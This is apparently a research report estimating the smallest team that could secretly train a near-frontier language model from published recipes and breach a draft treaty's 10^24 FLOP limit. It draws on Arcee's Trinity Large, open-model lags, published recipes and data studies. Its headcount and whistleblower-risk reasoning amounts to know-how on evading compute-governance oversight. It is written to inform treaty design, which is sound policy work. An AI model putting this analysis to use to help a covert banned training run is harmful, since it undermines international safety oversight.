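# The smallest team that could train a near-frontier AI model from published recipes

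## What counts as a near-frontier model and who counts as the team

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are produced by training runs that use thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Some researchers think ever larger runs could end in disaster and want governments to ban the largest by treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit any run of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, which researchers use to measure training compute). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need official approval and monitoring. If a government or a company set out to break such a ban, how few people could carry out a forbidden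 run in secret?

Headcount matters because anyone who knows a training run's purpose could reveal it. Most of the detection methods in the draft, such as tracking chips and monitoring power consumption, rely on physical traces, but the draft also lists whistleblowers. Suppose each person who knows the project's real purpose has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. The risk of exposure is then 18% with twenty people and 87% with two hundred. The 1% is made up, and real people don't act independently, since a leader recruits the most trusted first and one worried colleague can embolden another. Even so, a project known to six people would be much harder to detect through whistleblowers than one known to six hundred.

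### From raw text to a finished model

A team training a model starts by gathering text and code, much of it from the web. It removes duplicates and junk, decides how much of each kind of data to keep, and splits what remains into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A current model needs trillions of tokens.

Before committing to an expensive run, the team trains many small models to compare data mixtures and settings, and to check that improvements still hold as models get larger. Most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A published training recipe lets a newcomer skip some of that work, though how much is hard to tell. MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese labs that can read whatever their rivals publish, still used much more compute for experiments than for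 final runs. But both were also looking for their own improvements, so a team content to copy might need far fewer experiments.

Pretraining comes next, and it is usually the largest single computation. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in a stretch of text, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make the right token more likely. The work runs on thousands of chips that must stay synchronized, and chips sometimes fail. The prediction error can also jump suddenly, which engineers call a loss spike, and the run may recover on its own or be ruined. The software therefore regularly saves checkpoints, copies from which the team can restart. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

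Post-training turns the base model into something useful. The team first trains it to imitate worked examples, a technique called distillation if a stronger model wrote them. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Somebody has to supply the tasks and a way of scoring the attempts that the model cannot cheat.

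Evaluation continues throughout development. The team tests checkpoints during pretraining and compares versions during post-training. At some point a person has to decide whether the model is good enough, or whether it scored well only because the test questions had leaked into the training data.

### The size of a run

A simple rule gives the compute that pretraining needs:

C = 6ND

C is the number of FLOP, N the number of active parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. N counts only active parameters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through a small part of the model.

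DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is a little over three times the limit in the draft treaty. DeepSeek would have had to stop training a model of the same shape at about 4.5 trillion tokens to stay under it. The draft, by Scher and colleagues, would also ban gathering more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia training chip, outside monitored facilities. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a good rate for an H100, 16 of them would take about 16 years to complete this run.

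The rule covers only pretraining. Small experiments, abandoned attempts and reinforcement learning use additional compute, so a project's total can be several times what its final run uses.

### How far behind the best open models are

The frontier is the capability level of the strongest models at a given date. Outsiders can't measure it exactly, because the leading companies don't release everything they have, but they can compare the models that are public. Some of these are closed, meaning customers can send them questions but the developer keeps the parameters. Others have open weights, so anyone may download the parameters, run the model and train it further.

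In this report, a near-frontier model is a general language model about as capable as the best open-weight models of its day. That level is a sensible target for a small secret team because developers of open models often publish a good deal about how they made them. A model at that level would also fall under the proposed ban. In the data behind Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models, leading open-weight models released between November 2025 and January 2026 took roughly 4 to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The same dataset's estimate for GPT-5, a closed OpenAI model from August 2025, is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which Epoch labels speculative.

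Epoch measured how far open models trail using its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model in existence had not been significantly better. The average lag was four months. This test is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

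The gap in points suggests that the longer figure is closer to the truth. The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found in a separate analysis that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months and a gain of 11 takes more than nine. Epoch says its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones and because the index leaves out models that the closed labs have not released.

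Government testers have found gaps of similar size. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked only two months behind. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because it committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. Two months later, in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI judged that model, released in June by Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of six months by release date. The drop from eight months to six is too small, and the error bars too wide, to establish that open models were catching up.

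In September, a Mozilla report put the lag of Chinese open-weight models at four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A fair working range for 2026 is four to eight months behind the best public models, though estimates in the lower half of that range depend on lenient tests or public benchmarks.

### What a lag in months leaves out

A single lag is an average over very different tasks. CAISI's July scores for GLM-5.2 and two closed models from April 2026 show how different, in per cent:

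| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in public code | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (not public) | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
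| ExploitBench | Building attacks on a browser component | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

The three models score equally well on mathematics, but the test is too easy to reveal any gap between them. On PortBench, which no developer could have prepared a model for, GLM-5.2 scores little more than half as high as either closed model. It also scores no higher than the older DeepSeek V4 Pro, although CAISI considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

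How far an open model trails closed ones depends on the length of the task as well as its subject. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on cyberattack skills (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). On short, self-contained tasks, it matched closed models four months older. On a simulated break-in to a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute treats this second comparison as weaker evidence because it ran few such simulations, and a model can stall at a step either because it lacks the skill or because it loses track of the task. If the pattern holds elsewhere, though, an open model that looks four months behind on short tasks could be more than half a year behind on long tasks it must complete alone.

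Lags published in the autumn of 2026 need the same care, because much of the testing covered only cybersecurity. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the company behind Claude, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's next model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. Anthropic had announced the first model with that ability, Claude Mythos Preview, only five months earlier. CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited these findings in a joint report, which argued that a safe six-month American lead "no longer holds" in critical areas, above all cybersecurity.

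The lead looks more solid when measured by score. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry at Epoch, placed GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. The two results are compatible, since managing a feat at all is easier than managing it as often as the closed models do. Anthropic also sells closed models that compete with Zhipu's, which is a reason to rely more on the index. A new release does not always close the gap. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July and found it significantly below the most recent frontier models on preliminary cyber tests.

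All these lags apply only on the day of comparison, because the frontier keeps advancing. A team that needs a year to reproduce today's best open-weight model will finish about a year and a half behind the best closed ones.

### Who counts as the team

People who give the size of an AI team often draw the line in different places. Four groups need separate counts.

| Group | Who belongs to it | Do they know the purpose? |
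|---|---|---|
| Core team | People who design, launch, repair and judge the training run | Almost always |
| Other insiders | Anyone else who knows, such as the official who approved the project or the person who pays for it | Yes |
| Unwitting helpers | People who work for the project under some other description, such as technicians who replace chips | No |
| Outside contributors | Authors of the papers, software and open weights that the project uses | No, and they have no contact with it |

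In a hypothetical project, one researcher picks a published recipe, adapts it and launches the pretraining run. Five colleagues prepare the data, keep the cluster working, handle post-training and test the results. Fourteen other people know what the project is for, including the data centre director, the head of security and two officials. Another 180 people install chips, maintain the cooling or write practice problems, and believe they work for an ordinary cloud business.

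The size of the team depends on who is counted. One person could fairly be credited with training the base model, but twenty people know enough to reveal the secret, and two hundred are on the payroll. None of these counts includes the thousands of people who wrote the software and papers that the researcher started from.

The relevant count in this case is the core team of six when asking whether so few people can do the work, and the twenty insiders when asking whether the project can stay secret. Outside contributors add nothing to the risk of exposure, and they are a large part of the reason the core team can be small. Unwitting helpers pose some risk. They cannot reveal a purpose they do not know, but they can notice that something is odd, and a technician who works out what the chips are doing becomes an insider.

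The team includes the people who direct AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and check their work, but not the agents themselves. Someone who leaves after a month still knows the secret, so the count of insiders includes everyone who has ever known it and can be much higher than the number of people working on any one day. If the project copies the outputs of a stronger model, that model's developers count as outside contributors unless they know what the copying is for.

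The author list of a model's technical report matches none of the four groups, although it is the usual evidence for how many people a laboratory needed. It can include managers, interns and specialists who worked on the model for a week, and it generally omits the staff who ran the building's cooling.

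## How many people small laboratories have needed

The best-documented case of a small team training a large model from scratch is Trinity Large, which the San Francisco startup Arcee AI released in January 2026. Arcee had about 30 staff, and its leaders have talked openly about money, mistakes and who did what. Even so, a fair count of the people behind the model could be 2, 13, 30 or 66, depending on who is included.

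### Trinity Large

Mark McQuade founded Arcee in 2023, and for two years it adapted other companies' open models for business customers. In an interview for Interconnects, Nathan Lambert's newsletter on open models, McQuade explained that many American customers would not use Chinese models, while Meta, the main American supplier, was withdrawing from open models. Arcee released AFM-4.5B, a small model of its own, in July 2025 and immediately decided to build a very large one. It committed 65 to 70% of its capital to the project. It also gave up most of its customer work because the same few people would have had to do both.

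Arcee first trained two smaller models, Trinity Nano with 6 billion parameters and Trinity Mini with 26 billion. It trained each on 10 trillion tokens with 512 chips, which took a little over 30 days for Nano and about 45 for Mini. Mini was also practice for the big run. The team spent about two months choosing an architecture from published papers, and preferred methods that another laboratory had already used successfully. It adopted Muon, a recent optimizer (the procedure that turns prediction errors into parameter changes), partly because Moonshot had used it for its Kimi model. Lambert, who helps build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit, said Ai2 would have wanted serious evidence before adopting Muon.

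Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, and Arcee trained it on 17 trillion tokens. The rule for pretraining compute gives:

6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (17 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is about a third more than the draft treaty would allow. Arcee also published a copy of the model saved after 10 trillion tokens. Training to that point had used about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which would have been under the limit but still in the range that needs approval and monitoring.

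The run used between a fifth and a third of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for the leading open-weight models of the same winter, and about a fiftieth of Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5, which is more than a year old.

Pretraining took 33 days on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, according to *Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's launch post. Each chip therefore averaged about 2.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, little more than half the rate that a well-run H100 sustains, although the B300 is roughly twice as fast as chips of the H100's generation. This calculation omits some of the operations the chips performed, and the 33 days may include stoppages, but Arcee probably left much of the hardware's speed unused. Lucas Atkins, its chief technology officer, acknowledged this in the Interconnects interview. The chips were so new that some of the software did not yet support them properly. A small team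 can therefore partly make up for missing engineers by using more chips, or the same chips for longer. At Arcee's speed, the same cluster could complete a run as large as those of the leading open models in 100 to 150 days.

The first attempts to train Trinity Large failed. In each of the model's mixture-of-experts layers, a router sends every token to 4 of 256 small sub-networks, called experts. Training looked normal for about a trillion tokens. Then the routers began sending too many tokens to some experts and too few to others, and the model stopped improving. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes three repairs, including a lower learning rate, that each helped for a while before the problem returned.

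Arcee had budgeted for just over 30 days of pretraining, which left no time for a long diagnosis, so the engineers made six changes at once. One was a new method for balancing the experts, which they had tried only briefly on very small models. They also went back from 8-bit to more precise 16-bit arithmetic. The restarted run went smoothly to the end, and nobody had time to find out which changes had mattered. One of the six did not work at first because a bug had set its strength to zero, and the team had to introduce it partway through the run.

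A larger laboratory could have tested the changes side by side. Arcee's approach needed fewer people, but it depended more on the engineers' judgement and on luck.

### How good the model was

The January release had only light post-training because pretraining had taken most of the cluster time. It scored 24% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, and overall it was roughly level with Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released nine months earlier. The base model was better than these results suggest. Sirovatka and colleagues found it competitive with the base model of GLM-4.5, Arcee's chosen target, which Zhipu had released in July 2025. On that comparison, Arcee's pretraining was about six months behind a leading Chinese laboratory's.

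Arcee finished a reasoning version in April, after roughly two more months of reinforcement learning and other post-training. The model scored 96.3% on the AIME problems, level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. On the coding test SWE-bench Verified, it scored 63.2%, compared with 75.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, then a leading closed model, according to VentureBeat. It scored 76.3% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, where CAISI measured 91.4% for GLM-5.2 three months later.

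These tests are a weak basis for estimating a precise lag, because different testers ran them and Arcee chose which results to publish. But they suggest that Trinity Large was a step below the best open-weight models, and so not quite near-frontier as this report uses the term. Arcee's chief executive, McQuade, seems to agree, having said in September that the goal was to catch up with Chinese open-weight models (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*).

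Arcee spent $20 million on compute, salaries, data, storage and operations for four models over six months, according to its launch post. This total is often misdescribed, as when VentureBeat attributed all of it to the single 33-day run. Arcee published the figure in January, so it cannot include all the work on the April version. It may also leave out part of the cost of the data. DatologyAI, which prepared the data, used other models to generate more than 8 trillion tokens of it on clusters that peaked at 2,048 H100s. DatologyAI doesn't say in its account who paid for the clusters.

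### Who did the work

Lambert asked how many people spent most of their time on the model, and Atkins said that thirteen at Arcee worked on it every day. Varun Singh was the pretraining lead, and Atkins led pretraining and architecture more broadly. The number is credible because Atkins gave it in passing and returned to it later when he explained why the company could not train its own models and serve ten customers at once.

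Two other companies did essential parts of the job. DatologyAI curated all the pretraining data. It filtered web text, chose the mixture, and used models to rewrite good documents in other forms, such as questions and answers. Atkins described the partnership as almost an extension of Arcee's research team. Prime Intellect, a startup that also trains models, managed the clusters and supplied the software for reinforcement learning. Cluster management matters more than outsiders may think, because rented clusters can vary greatly in reliability, as Reka, another small laboratory, found. The Trinity technical report lists two Prime Intellect engineers first.

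The report lists contributors from all three companies, which makes it possible to count the same project in several ways:

| Who is counted | People |
|---|---|
| Leaders of pretraining at Arcee | 2 |
| Arcee staff working on the model every day | 13 |
| Arcee's whole staff | about 30 |
| Arcee staff credited in the technical report | 29 |
| Prime Intellect staff credited | 7 |
| DatologyAI staff credited | 30 |
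| Everyone credited | 66 |

The risk of exposure depends heavily on which row is used. If each person has a 1% chance of exposing the project, which is a made-up figure, a team of thirteen has a 12% risk of exposure and a team of sixty-six has a 48% risk.

Press coverage mostly used the figure of 30, as when VentureBeat called Arcee "a team of only 30 people" at the model's release. That is more than twice the number of people who worked on the model daily, but it excludes the 37 people credited at the two partners.

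A secret project could not simply copy this arrangement. The seven people from Prime Intellect would be part of the project's core team, or at least insiders, because people who keep a training run going on thousands of chips can see what it is. The thirty people from DatologyAI would also be insiders if they worked as closely with the project as they did with Arcee.

The data work is the easier of the two to replace. Lambert pointed out that another team could download the best fully open dataset, though he expected the resulting model to be somewhat worse and thought the open collections still contained too few tokens. The people who prepared the dataset would then count as outside contributors, so the team could need as many as thirty fewer members of its own.

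### Credits on other models

No other small laboratory has described its staffing in as much detail, but technical reports at least list their authors. Sirovatka and colleagues print the full author lists of several other models in their references, and counting the names gives the following:

| Model | Developer | Date of report | People credited | Scope of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | DeepSeek | January 2024 | 17 | A new architecture |
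| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | about 200 | The company's main model |
| OLMo 2 | Ai2 | January 2025 | 42 | A family of fully open models |
| Olmo 3 | Ai2 | December 2025 | 67 | Its successor |
| INTELLECT-3 | Prime Intellect | December 2025 | 22 | Further training of another developer's open weights |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Xiaomi | January 2026 | about 125 | A large mixture-of-experts model |
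| Trinity Large | Arcee AI and partners | February 2026 | 66 | Three models trained from scratch |

The first three rows describe work done mostly in 2023 and 2024, when there were fewer good recipes to copy and coding assistants were much weaker. The table includes Xiaomi, a large phone maker, for comparison.

The lists in the table range from 20 to 200 people for a strong model, but much of that spread reflects differences in who is included. DeepSeek's list grew more than tenfold in under a year, but the first report introduces an architecture, while the second lists everyone who contributed to a flagship product. The later list includes data annotators and business and compliance staff as well as researchers and engineers, so DeepSeek did not necessarily need 200 people to design and run the training.

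INTELLECT-3 credits the fewest people of the recent models, but it is also the only one in the table whose developers skipped pretraining and started from weights somebody else had trained. Its 22 names therefore cannot show how many people a whole model needs. All seven Prime Intellect engineers credited on Arcee's Trinity Large also appear on INTELLECT-3, and the two reports came out about two months apart. At least some of the seven must have been dividing their time, so counting each as a full member of Arcee's team overstates the labour involved, though not the number of people who knew the secret.

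Ai2's OLMo 2 report credits 42 people and its Olmo 3 report credits 67. Thirty-five people appear on both lists, so the reports name 74 people in total. A laboratory that trains several generations of models gains and loses members along the way. A secret project that lasted several years would have the same turnover, which would increase the number of people who knew about it.

### Faults in the evidence

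Author lists usually include more people than a training run needed. A company loses almost nothing by crediting someone, and leaving someone out can cause resentment. Arcee's report lists 29 of the company's about 30 employees.

Headcounts from startups have a further weakness, because a startup that is raising money benefits from looking small and cheap, and journalists like that story. Arcee's story appealed to investors, who valued the company at more than $1 billion by September. The figure of thirty may still be accurate, but this incentive is a reason to rely more on the list of named contributors, including partners, than on the claim of a tiny team.

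A more serious problem is that other companies of Arcee's size may have tried and failed without publishing anything. Arcee bet most of its capital on one model. If the experts had collapsed again after the six changes, there would probably have been no model, technical report or interview, and Arcee would not appear in any table of small laboratories. Even the reports on successful models play down the trouble. The Trinity report's summary states that all three models finished training without a loss spike. This is true of the completed runs, but the report doesn't mention the runs that collapsed until the discussion near the end.

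One well-documented success is enough to show that a team of a given size can train such a model, however many failures stayed hidden. But the record gives almost no evidence of how likely the next team of that size is to succeed. A government planning to break an agreement would care about those odds, but it could also afford several attempts, which Arcee could not. Because a violator needs to succeed only once, people who design an agreement should mostly care about whether a team of that size can succeed at all.

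Members of small teams have often learned the trade at large laboratories, which may explain their success. Reka's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, among other places, and Fuli Luo is credited on DeepSeek-V3 and, a year later, on Xiaomi's model. In such cases a small headcount does not reflect the years of training that other organizations paid for, and a government could not reproduce the result by picking twenty able programmers.

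Arcee is a partial exception. *Tiny startup Arcee AI built a 400B open source LLM from scratch*, a press article, reports that McQuade had worked on the commercial side of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and that Atkins had built voice agents for cars. Arcee says it had never pretrained anything remotely like Trinity Large. But its engineers had two years of practice in post-training and three smaller models to learn from, and its partners had specialists in data and clusters, the two areas where Arcee was weakest. Arcee's leaders therefore did not need a background at a frontier laboratory, but the project still needed a good deal of expertise.

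None of these teams was trying to be as small as possible. Arcee wanted a competitive model by January 2026, before the model went out of date, and it hired and divided the work to meet that date. With a year instead of six months, some of the thirteen people could have done two jobs in turn. Atkins thinks being small helped, because a few people in one room could argue out a decision and act on it, and he intends to keep the team small. Lambert, who has worked on a larger team, considered thirteen reasonable and said of a serious modelling effort that "you need to have this many people, I think".

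### About twenty people

Arcee's thirteen people and Prime Intellect's seven make a core team of twenty. This is the best-supported estimate of how many people a capable organisation needed in late 2025 to train a model of this size from scratch and produce a usable release, if it could get its data from outside. The estimate may be somewhat high, since the seven probably worked on Trinity part-time and nobody was trying to keep the team small. It would be too low for a project that had to prepare its own data to the same standard. Adding all thirty of DatologyAI's contributors brings the total to fifty, although they were probably not all needed at once.

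Those twenty people produced a model slightly weaker than the best open ones, with a fraction of the compute used for those models. Making up the difference in compute would mostly take time and money, since a longer run on the same cluster needs the same kinds of engineers, though they would have to stay on call for months. It is less certain that so small a team could catch up in post-training. In January, Atkins said that Arcee's reinforcement learning still needed a lot more work, and he named matching DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen in post-training as the main challenge for the next six months. That could take more people than pretraining did, but how many is unclear from Arcee's experience.

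There is no public example of a team of fewer than about a dozen people training a comparable model from scratch while relying on human engineers. Even Arcee's team relied partly on AI, because Atkins was already using Claude Code and GLM-4.7 for much of his daily work. At the startup Mirendil, a single researcher carried out a training run, but AI agents took the place of most of the engineers.

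## What published recipes and open software supply, and what they omit

Arcee could choose Trinity's architecture from published papers, but an architecture is just one part of a training recipe. Most developers of open models explain how they built a model but don't release the text they trained it on.

Three releases show how much published recipes vary in openness and scale. In July 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 with a 47-page technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). The model is a mixture of experts with 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active, and was the largest open-weight model released up to that point. Ai2 disclosed far more about its Olmo 3 models, which are much smaller, with up to 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) came with the data, code, logs and saved checkpoints. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025)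 is a manual for people who want to train a model. It recounts what worked and what went wrong when the company trained SmolLM3, which has 3 billion parameters.

### The parts of a recipe

A developer that releases a model's weights must also reveal its architecture, because nobody could run the model without it. Kimi K3's configuration file, for example, lists which of the model's 93 layers use full attention (comparing each token with all earlier ones) and which use a substitute that needs less computation (*How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*). Laboratories also borrow freely from one another's designs. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten open models from January and February 2026 and finds familiar parts in most of them. Trinity Large combines DeepSeek's style of experts with attention methods similar to those in Olmo 3, SmolLM3 and Alibaba's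 Qwen3-Next. Zhipu's GLM-5 uses two of DeepSeek's attention methods. Raschka could describe MiniMax M2.5's architecture even though it was the first model on the list without a detailed technical report.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, comes with the weights for the same reason. A new team can reuse an existing one, which takes a single line in Hugging Face's sample configuration.

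The optimizer and learning-rate schedule can't be read from a model's weights, so they become public only if the developer describes them. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, normally rises at the start of a run and falls towards the end. Hugging Face collected these settings for eight open models. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, was trained with the AdamW optimizer, a peak learning rate of 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ after 2,000 warm-up steps, and batches that grew from 12.6 million to 62.9 million tokens. The collection has few gaps, though Hugging Face could give the scale of Kimi K2's random starting parameters only as "likely 0.006".

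A parallelism plan divides the work among the chips. Groups of chips can process different text using identical copies of the model. Within a group, each chip can hold some of the layers, a slice of every layer or some of the experts. Technical reports often describe the plan, but the best plan depends on the number of chips, their memory and the connections between them. A team with a different cluster has to rework part of the published plan.

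Reports also describe the measures that kept a run stable, such as the limits Moonshot placed on large values inside Kimi K3, but they rarely describe those that failed.

Evaluation takes work to copy. Small models score no better than chance on many benchmarks, so a team that uses small models to compare data mixtures with little compute needs tests on which those models' scores differ. Ettinger and colleagues built and released such tests, along with software that removes test questions from training data.

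The main omission is the training data. Moonshot described how it collected K3's data but did not release it, so outsiders cannot repeat the run from scratch, as Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* notes. For the previous model, *Kimi K2* (2025) gives the amount of training text as 15.5 trillion tokens. Commercial competition and copyright law both give developers reasons to disclose no more than that. Ai2, which sells no model, released a pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens and the 6 trillion it selected from that pool to pretrain Olmo 3.

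| Part | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 | SmolLM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Complete | Complete | Complete, with tests of alternatives |
| Tokenizer | Released | Released | Released, with advice on choosing one |
| Data | Method of collection only | All of it, with the code that selected it | Public datasets, listed by name |
| Optimizer and schedule | Described | Complete, in code | Complete, with reasons |
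| Parallelism | Described, with some of the software | Complete, in code | Complete, with advice |
| Stability measures | Mainly those that worked | Code and training logs | Failures as well as repairs |
| Evaluation | Scores, partly on in-house tests | Tests and code | Choice of tests, with reasons |

The most complete recipe does not produce a near-frontier model. The best Olmo 3 version scored 78.1% on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, while Arcee's April version of Trinity, itself a step below the best open models, scored 96.3%. Even so, repeating Olmo 3 would break the draft treaty. Ai2 pretrained the 32-billion-parameter model on 5.5 trillion tokens, not counting two short later stages:

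6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The process from the start of pretraining to the evaluation of the first reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. This excludes the research that produced the recipe, so it is a fair guide to what a team would pay just to repeat the run.

### Training software

A team can now download most of the software needed to train a model on thousands of chips, which laboratories once had to write themselves. This software splits the model and the data among the chips, combines the adjustments that each chip calculates, times the communication so that chips don't sit idle, and saves checkpoints from hundreds of machines at once. A mistake in any of these steps can slow a run down or make the model worse in ways that are hard to notice.

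Two of the best-known packages are Megatron-LM, from Nvidia, and TorchTitan, from the developers of PyTorch, the most widely used software for building neural networks. In Hugging Face's comparison, Megatron has about 93,000 lines of core code and a longer record, which includes training Kimi K2, but beginners find it hard to modify. TorchTitan has about 7,000 lines and is easier to change, but it is newer, and its developers were still improving its support for mixtures of experts. Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI startup, built its internal pretraining software by modifying a copy of TorchTitan.

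Open software can also be fast. Ai2 trained Olmo 3 with software it has published, and the pretraining times that Ettinger and colleagues report work out to about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per H100, including interruptions. Arcee reached 2.3 × 10¹⁴ per chip on chips roughly twice as fast as the H100. A team that picks common chips and mature software therefore needs fewer engineers to make the two work together.

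Developers have also begun to share the software that new architectures need. With Kimi K3, Moonshot released its code for the new attention method, for communication between experts and for the isolated virtual computers in which the model practised tasks. *Kimi K3*, a set of study notes by Diogenes, counts six code repositories under permissive licences, though two are demonstrations written by the model itself. A team that copies K3's design can therefore skip some of the most specialised programming.

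Nobody seems to have measured how much labour published recipes and open software save, but Hugging Face's history allows a rough comparison. In 2021 and 2022, it led a project to train BLOOM, an open counterpart to OpenAI's GPT-3. Dozens of contributors worked for a year to build the training software, the tokenizer and the dataset. Hugging Face now thinks that two or three people with enough compute could pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3.

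If both statements are right, the labour for pretraining has fallen at least tenfold. Software explains only part of that drop, since new teams also inherit public datasets and well-tested settings. BLOOM's builders also already had some open software to use, a package called DeepSpeed. The figure of "two or three" is the opinion of very experienced people and covers only pretraining. Arcee had two pretraining leads, which fits that estimate, but they had a lot of help from partners.

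### How much of the progress came from data

The more data contributes to a model's quality, the more a team loses when a recipe comes without its data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure that contribution. They took published model recipes and public datasets representative of their time, from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, whose developers released their code, data and logs with *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). The datasets ran from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, to sets such as Ultra-FineWeb, which is far larger and whose makers used a trained classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

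Patel and Han then combined recipes and datasets from different years, pairing old recipes with new data and new recipes with old data. They trained models on these combinations with various amounts of compute, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They ranked the models by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks rather than by prediction error, because some datasets are easier to predict than others. To reduce noise, they repeated runs with different random starting points.

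At the largest size, six years of better data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and six years of better model recipes had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, and data accounts for roughly two thirds of it on a logarithmic scale. The gains were also largely independent, since a formula that adds one term for the recipe and one for the dataset explained 88% of the variation in scores. This suggests that a team copying published work can usually combine an architecture from one laboratory with data from another.

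Every dataset in Patel and Han's experiment was public, so a new team can get the whole twelvefold gain by downloading the latest one. A laboratory that keeps its data secret withholds only the advantage of that data over the best public data. Patel and Han did not measure this advantage, so their results do not show that a recipe without data lacks two thirds of its value.

Olmo 3 gives some idea of how much private data helps. Ettinger and colleagues compared their best model with Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size whose training data Alibaba did not release. Olmo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens. It scored higher on the AIME 2025 problems (78.1% against 70.9%) and lower on the GPQA science questions (57.5% against 67.3%). Qwen 3 was several months older, and the models also differed in post-training, but the result suggests that private data gave a model of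 this size a lead of months rather than years.

At the near-frontier level the lead is harder to estimate. Moonshot says that K3 uses compute about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, and it credits the architecture, training methods and data together. If data contributed two thirds of this gain, as in Patel and Han's experiment, a team that copied everything else but had data only as good as K2's would need about 1.8 times as much compute as Moonshot to match K3. The split is a guess, but a team can sometimes make up for missing data with more chips instead of more people.

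All of this evidence comes from very small models. A single H100 could do 10¹⁹ FLOP in about seven hours, and the draft treaty's limit is 100,000 times that amount. Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can learn from a huge and rather messy collection. Strict filtering can even do harm if it leaves so little text that the model has to train on it dozens of times. Patel and Han also think that better model recipes have helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot detect. Both points suggest that data accounts for a smaller share of the gain at the scale that matters for a treaty.

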